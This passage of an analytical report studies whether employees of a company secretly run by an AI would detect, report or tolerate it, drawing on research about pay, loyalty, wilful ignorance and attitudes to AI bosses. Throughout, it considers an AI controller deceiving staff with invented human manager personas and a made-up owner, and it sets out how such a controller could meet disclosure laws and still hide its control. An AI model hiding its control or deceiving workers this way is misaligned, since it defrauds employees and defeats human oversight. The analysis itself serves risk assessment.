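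A good cause can also attract staff. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier research in which advertising a job's social purpose drew many more applicants, and other research in which people accepted lower salaries for meaningful work. In their own experiment, however, wages for helping the gun-safety group were no lower than for a neutral task. A company that claimed to serve a good cause, as Peace Data did, might therefore recruit people more easily but still be unable to pay them less.

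None of this shows how much extra pay people would want to work for an AI with no owner. Some might find it as objectionable as selling weapons, and others might just find it odd.

### Whom staff would be loyal to

People are less willing to report someone they are close to. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 83 people how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, the average answer was 5.3 for a stranger, 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a close relative.

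The researchers then tried to change how much people valued loyalty. In two experiments, with 142 and 151 people, participants wrote about why loyalty matters more than fairness, or the reverse. Those who wrote in favour of loyalty were less willing to report offences, by 0.5 points in one experiment and 0.4 in the other. The essays made a clear difference when the offender was a friend or relative, but almost none when it was a stranger. A regional manager who has sent kind messages for a year may fall somewhere between a friend and a stranger.

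Another of their experiments, with 157 people who did small paid tasks online, came closer to a workplace. Participants wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw a careless piece of work by the previous participant. They could recommend that the researchers block this person from future studies. Those who had written about loyalty were less willing to report the person, scoring 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for those who had written about fairness.

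The previous participant didn't exist, and only six people expressed any suspicion about this or about the purpose of the study. Writing about loyalty for a few minutes had made people more protective of an invented colleague they had never spoken to, so an AI persona might benefit from the loyalty people feel towards anyone they work with.

Loyalty seems to have a smaller effect in real workplaces. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, of whom 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Excluding those who told only friends, family or co-workers, about 57% had reported it. Each extra point of worry about harming colleagues or the agency, on a four-point scale, was associated with 12% lower odds of reporting, which would reduce an average employee's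 chance of reporting from 57% to about 54%. An extra point of concern for people outside the agency, on a five-point scale, would raise it from 57% to about 64%.

Fear of retaliation and the importance people gave to bonuses and promotion predicted whether they said they would report wrongdoing in future, but not whether they had reported it in the past. People who doubted that the wrongdoing was serious, or that they had enough proof, were more likely to have stayed silent. Lack of proof would be a particular problem at an AI-controlled company, where employees might have seen dozens of odd things and still have no document that proved who was in charge.

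Employees in the survey described their worries after they had decided whether to report, so some may have been justifying their choice. The link with loyalty weakened once the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Federal employees are harder to dismiss than most private staff, so fear of losing a job may matter more elsewhere.

It also found that about 10% of the employees who had seen wrongdoing and answered the question had told an outside body such as the police, a journalist or a member of Congress. This is in line with the earlier guess of one in ten. Three-quarters of the employees who told an outside body had also told somebody inside.

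Loyalty could also lead people to speak up. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties, and that thinking about a wider group can make reporting easier. Brett and Stuart exposed Madbird partly to protect their colleagues. A courier who felt loyal to customers might report an AI that was overcharging them, while another might stay silent to protect everyone's jobs at the depot.

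People would probably stop feeling loyal to a manager once they learned that the manager was invented. Some might feel more betrayed because they had liked the manager. Loyalty to human colleagues could last much longer, because those colleagues would still be real and still need their wages. This loyalty is therefore more likely to keep people quiet after they have proof.

### A game about not wanting to know

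In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) designed a game to test whether people avoid information so that they can be selfish. One player chooses between options A and B, and the choice determines what both players earn. The game has two equally likely versions.

| Choice | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chooser $6, other player $1 | Chooser $6, other player $5 |
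| B | Chooser $5, other player $5 | Chooser $5, other player $1 |

Option A always pays the chooser a dollar more than option B. When Dana and colleagues told choosers that their interests conflicted with the other player's, 74% still picked B.

In the hidden-information condition, choosers knew their own earnings but not which version they were playing. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% chose without looking. When interests conflicted, only 37% of choosers picked B, half the earlier share, and everyone who hadn't looked picked A.

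Some people might have left the button unclicked out of laziness. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the other player's earnings and one that didn't. Choosers had to open one of them, and not even the researchers could tell who had picked what. Among 54 students, half of whom were choosers, 53% opened the folder that kept the earnings hidden. When interests conflicted, 22% picked B, compared with 78% when they knew the earnings from the start.

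Later studies found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% avoided learning the consequences of their choices. According to *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, 55% of people made the generous choice when they knew the consequences and 39% did when they could avoid knowing. The drop of about 16 percentage points compares with 37 in the original experiment and 56 in Larson and Capra's.

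### Not knowing, not asking and refusing to know

A bookkeeper is wilfully ignorant if they find a file called "ownership" and close it because reading it could mean having to resign. The term doesn't cover a packer who has never wondered who owns the company, or one who has wondered but been too busy to look it up.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tried to measure how much of the ignorance in the game is like the bookkeeper's. In some trials, the chooser's earnings went to a third person, so the chooser had nothing to gain from either option. People who avoid information to excuse their own selfishness should have had no reason to do so here. Many choosers still avoided it, perhaps because they were lazy, inattentive or confused, or didn't want to choose between two strangers.

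Their six studies of 6,421 people suggest that some people do avoid information to protect their self-image, but less than half as many as the usual comparison would suggest. Much of the 40% in the meta-analysis may therefore be people who didn't bother to ask. The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically, so those who looked may have been more interested in doing the right thing.

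Self-image might matter more in a career than in a short game. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review research on how people protect their beliefs about what kind of person they are. A bookkeeper who takes pride in being honest would find it painful to learn that ten years of careful work had helped a fraud. That might be a reason not to investigate, although the same pride could lead another bookkeeper to do so.

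How often people avoid information also depends heavily on the situation. In *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that the share of people who avoided the information ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies. Ignorance is more common when people are short of time, when information costs more and when they will stay ignorant unless they act to find out. All of these could apply to a busy employee who would have to search company registers to identify the owner.

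But some studies found no effect, including several in which one player had to trust another, so the game could be a poor guide to how people treat colleagues who rely on them. Grossman and Hua also report that presenting the situation as corruption, or encouraging empathy, did not reduce ignorance. Ethics posters alone might therefore not be enough to make staff ask who owns the company.

### From one dollar to a salary

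The chooser in the game gives up $1 out of $6. An employee who resigns gives up a whole salary until they find another job, and may have a mortgage to pay. Exley and Kessler found similar results when they raised the stakes tenfold, but the higher payment was still only $6, up from 60 cents. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when being fair costs them little. If the same holds for much larger sums, more people would avoid finding out the truth about their employer than avoid finding out whether their choice loses a stranger $4.

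On the other hand, an employee might be helping to do much more harm than a laboratory participant who leaves a folder closed. An employee who has started to suspect a crime also risks prosecution, as Krook's discussion of wilful ignorance makes clear, and the participant does not.

The game also ends after one choice, whereas an employee has to avoid the answer every working day. If a suspicious employee has a 10% chance each month of giving in and looking, and the months are independent, there is a 72% chance that the employee will have looked by the end of a year. The months may not be independent, because people who have avoided a question for six months can get used to avoiding it. But employees can also learn the answer without looking, for example when a colleague brings it up over lunch.

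The players also know that there is something to find out and exactly how to find it out. An employee who has never thought of AI control knows neither, so the game is relevant only to someone who already has doubts. In the earlier illustrative calculation, one in five suspicious employees found the right explanation. If 40% of suspicious employees refused to investigate, this would fall to 12%, and each employee's chance of exposing the company in a year would fall from 1.5% to 0.9%. For 50 staff acting independently, the chance of exposure would fall from 53% to 36%. Wilful ignorance on this scale would give the company some protection, but less than it would get if staff reported their concerns only to their managers.

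### Before suspicion, during it and after proof

Before staff suspect anything, not knowing is almost certainly the main reason they don't object, since they can't object to something they haven't thought of. Pay is the next most important factor, mainly because unpaid employees start asking questions. Loyalty matters little at this stage because nobody is yet thinking of reporting anyone.

Once an employee has doubts, ignorance is probably still the strongest of the three, but it starts to depend on pay. A bonus or stock options may be a reason not to ask, while someone with another job offer has less to lose by asking. It is hard to say how much of the silence would be wilful, because the doubters would also be busy and might honestly think they had too little proof. Loyalty seems weaker here, judging by the survey of federal employees, although a likeable manager could make people slower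 to investigate.

Once employees have proof, they can no longer use ignorance as an excuse, and pay is the most likely reason for them to stay. Most participants in the first Swiss experiment offered to do the dishonest job at least once, and Fedir Hladyr stayed at Combi Security for years after he realised what it was. Loyalty to colleagues is probably the second most likely reason, but it may have more influence on whether people talk than on whether they stay. An employee could resign in disgust and still not call the police, because friends at the company would lose their jobs.

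## How people treat a boss they know is an AI

Suppose an employee at an AI-controlled company proves that the regional manager is software and tells everyone at work. The discovery could do the company a lot of harm if most of the staff would resign or complain, but very little if most wouldn't mind. In polls, people say they would object to an AI boss, but most people who dealt with one in studies carried on.

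### What people tell pollsters

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults whether they would take a job in which they reported directly to an AI program that gave them their work and decided their schedule. Eighty percent were unwilling and 15% were willing.

Well under half of every group was willing to work for an AI boss. Millennials were the most willing generation, at 19%, and people born before 1946 were the least, at 7%. In households earning under $50,000 a year, 20% were willing, compared with 11% to 13% in richer ones. Perhaps people with less money feel less able to turn down a job over who the boss is.

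The question was about taking a new job, though. Unwitting employees already have the job and would have to give up a salary to act on the same opinion. The question also didn't mention who owned the company. Most people probably imagined an ordinary employer that used software to manage them, so even more might object to an AI with no human above it.

People seem to dislike AI most when it has the final say. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI make final hiring decisions without human supervision, but 34% would let it assist. Most respondents (76%) wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

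British employees sounded less hostile when asked about productivity. Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job* reports a poll of 600 full-time employees, in which 36.7% thought they would be more productive if an AI replaced their line manager and 25.5% thought they would be less so. But 74.2% still wanted feedback on their performance from their line manager, and only 14.2% wanted it from an AI. Directors and other top staff were the keenest, with 64% expecting to be more productive, compared with 26.2% of entry-level employees. A careers firm commissioned the poll, and a sample of 600 can't have included many directors. Still, the human manager who signs on behalf of an AI-controlled company might mind an AI boss less than the warehouse staff would.

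### Applicants who could choose an AI

A much larger study, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), recorded what people did when an AI interviewed them for a real job. The researchers worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI, called Anna, spoke to applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human would review the interview and make the hiring decision.

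About 5% of the people assigned to Anna ended the interview after it told them it was an AI, because they were unwilling to speak to one. Fortune (2025) reported that they left "once they realized" what they were speaking with, which could wrongly suggest that they had detected it themselves.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office. Even among applicants who said in a follow-up survey that they expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% of those given a choice had picked the AI.

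This doesn't necessarily mean they liked talking to it. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, suggests they may have chosen it for convenience, for a more standardised interview, or because they believed it would be fairer. Anna could interview people at any time, including straight after the invitation. Anna also called applicants who were slow to choose, explained how the interview worked and asked which interviewer they preferred. Someone already on the phone to the AI might well choose it to get the interview over with.

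The applicants didn't seem to hold the AI against the employer. Those Anna interviewed accepted 92.1% of job offers, compared with 93.6% after a human interview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They found the conversation less natural but were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend. In a later version of the study (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the people hired after AI interviews were also no less productive.

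The 80% who were unwilling in the American poll far exceeds the 5% who left in the Philippines, but the two figures measure different things. The applicants in the Philippines spent up to 20 minutes with an AI that had no power to hire them, while the poll asked about an AI that would run respondents' working day. In a company with 50 staff, 5% would be two or three resignations, which the company could handle without much trouble, but 80% would be 40, which it might not survive.

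### Pay cuts from a machine

People may also object less to bad treatment from a machine than from a person. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a small workplace inside the video game Minecraft. They recruited 382 players as workers, who had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

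Some workers had a human manager, who was a skilled player. Others had an AI that followed rules about how quickly a worker should progress. The human managers gave the top rating 46% of the time, and the AI 1%. Workers under the AI earned an average of 18 cents a round, compared with 29 under the human managers, but they felt no less fairly treated overall, and there was no clear drop in their motivation.

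When a human manager rated them, workers thought the rating much less fair if it was lower than the one they had given themselves. That effect was less than half as strong when the AI rated them. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see a machine's decisions as less intentional, so a low rating feels less like an insult.

Workers were less tolerant of a second AI, which was trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos and paid only 11 cents a round. They thought it was unfair, and their motivation fell. The experiment also made protest difficult, because the workers finished in about 40 minutes and couldn't talk to each other, whereas a packer who gets a low rating can show it to coworkers in the canteen.

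In another group, a human manager gave the ratings after seeing a recommendation from the first AI. These workers reacted much as they did to a human acting alone. An employee who believes that a persona is a real person would probably react the same way, and take a small pay rise as a personal slight. A company secretly run by an AI would therefore get less of the tolerance that people show machines. An employee who later learns the truth might mind last year's poor review less, but feel more hurt by the friendly messages that came with it.

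### Instructions that seem wrong

An AI boss seems to have less authority than a human one when it asks for something unethical. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott tested this in four experiments with 1,701 people, published as *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2024). Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor, including in a final experiment where their choices affected real money. This seems to be partly because people see less of a mind in an AI. The difference also depended on a person's age and how readily they usually comply.

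An older and much smaller experiment had a similar result, although the task was only boring. Cormier and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, and pressed them to continue when they wanted to stop. When a human gave the orders, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when a small humanoid robot did.

If this holds in real jobs, employees who discovered that their boss was an AI would obey it less, especially when the work was most harmful. A bookkeeper who might falsify an invoice for a human boss would be more likely to refuse an AI. But 46% of people still obeyed even a toy-sized robot, and a company may need only one bookkeeper who is willing to do it.

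An AI controller might not need a human bookkeeper. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. People gave the orders in that research, but an AI controller could give the same orders to other software. Staff refusals would then matter mainly for tasks that require a person, such as signing a document or carrying a parcel.

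Most instructions at work aren't unethical, and people seem to follow those from an AI readily enough. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers whose tasks were coordinated by AI described its outputs as carrying "a presumption of correctness". They followed the outputs by default and had to justify doing anything else. They also had fewer of the conversations with managers and peers in which they used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. This could make it harder for staff to compare what they've noticed.

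### Drivers who already work for an app

Millions of people already work under algorithmic management, especially in ride-hailing and delivery. An app offers them jobs, sets the pay, tracks their location and may suspend them. Few would say they wanted a software boss, but they log in because they need the money or like the flexible hours. According to the research that Dong and colleagues review, drivers managed this way often work longer hours for lower earnings.

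Workers also resist. Dong and colleagues list three kinds of backlash: gaming the system, disengaging from the platform and organising collective resistance. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were turning off their apps together for a minute or two just before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised the fares, then the drivers logged back in. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that people had hung smartphones in trees near Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago area. The software apparently offered jobs to the nearest phone, and a phone in a tree could be nearer than any driver in the car park.

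To do this, drivers had to work out how the software behaved, test their ideas and share the results. Staff at an AI-controlled company could do the same with an AI manager's rota or bonuses, and might learn a great deal about it. But the drivers wanted better fares and more jobs. They already knew which company owned the app, and couldn't have learned that from surge prices. Staff who had learned how to get Fridays off might understand their manager very well but have little reason to report it.

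These drivers also show that people can dislike software management for years without leaving. Resignations at an AI-controlled company might be closer to 5% than to 80%, provided that it paid reliably and other jobs were scarce. This is a guess, because the drivers knew when they signed up that software would manage them. Nobody in these studies worked for a manager they thought was human and then learned it was an AI. The man who built Bengt's gym was amused and one of Luna's shop staff was content, but neither had spent a year confiding in a persona.

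Employees could be much angrier about the lie than about having an AI for a boss. An employee who told the regional manager about a divorce, and got a kind reply about the manager's own divorce, may be more upset that the story was false than that the manager was software.

### Laws that would make an employer tell

Some laws now require people to be told that they are dealing with an AI, or that an AI is making decisions about them. The table lists the main ones that could apply to staff.

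| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Has applied since 2 August 2026 | Whoever runs the system may be able to override the design |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and a human must decide on suspensions and dismissals | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 | Covers only digital labour platforms |
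| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employers must tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal | Has applied since 1 January 2026 | Doesn't reveal who controls the employer |
| California's bot law | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote | Has applied since July 2019 | Doesn't cover managing staff |
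| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses must give notice before using technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including employment | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Covers only businesses that meet the privacy law's thresholds |

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering a persona that emails staff. "Provider" in the Act mostly means the company that develops the system, and a large developer has good reasons to obey. But an agent running a company could often override the design by adding a single instruction, as in AISI's tests. To fine somebody for this, a regulator would have to find a person or company with money.

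The Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring a human to make certain decisions. If an AI-controlled delivery platform complied with it, a person would have to approve each dismissal. That person could ask awkward questions or sign whatever arrived, like LoPucki's nominee directors.

All of these laws depend on the employer's cooperation. An AI that has already invented a human owner for the bank is unlikely to send staff the honest notice that Illinois requires.

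The laws could still help indirectly by giving staff something definite to report, even at an otherwise honest AI-controlled firm. In Illinois, an employee could now complain that an AI had dismissed a colleague without the required notice, and the state would have an ordinary reason to ask the employer for its records. Honest human managers would also have reason to ask head office which decisions an AI had made, because they would have to explain themselves to an inspector.

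An AI controller could obey every law in the table and still hide that it runs the company. It could tell all the staff that an AI sets their rota and rates their work, hire a person to approve dismissals, and make up only the company's owner.

### When an AI manager is ordinary

As AI managers become more common, staff will presumably be quicker to suspect that their own manager is one, which makes an AI-controlled company easier to expose. They may also be less alarmed by the idea, which makes the company harder to expose.

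So far, people are getting used to AI but not growing to like it. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about it. Quinnipiac University found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Opinions may soften once more people have had an AI boss, but these polls don't show any softening yet.

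How people respond to an AI boss could change faster than their opinion of one. An employee who realised in 2024 that the manager was software might have told everybody, including a journalist, while one who realised it in 2030 might only mention it at dinner, or not mention it at all.

The two changes could cancel out, as in this invented example. Suppose that today 20% of employees with an AI manager suspect that it is an AI, and half of those check who owns the company, so 10% check. If AI managers became ordinary, 80% might suspect, but perhaps only one in ten of those would check the owner, which is 8% of the total. Slightly fewer employees would then find out who controlled the AI, even though four times as many suspected they had an AI manager.

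If AI managers became common, having one would also be weaker evidence that no human is in charge, as the earlier example with Bayes' rule showed. Ordinary AI management probably helps a hidden controller more than it hurts, because staff have a true and boring explanation for most of what they notice.

Disclosure laws could change this if most employers obeyed them. When every honest firm announces its AI managers, a firm that passes one off as a person looks dishonest, and its staff have reason to wonder what else it is hiding. If three in ten suspicious employees then checked the owner, instead of one in ten, the share who checked would rise from 8% to 24%. The AI could avoid that suspicion by announcing its AI managers too, but its staff could still ask whether anyone had ever met the owner.
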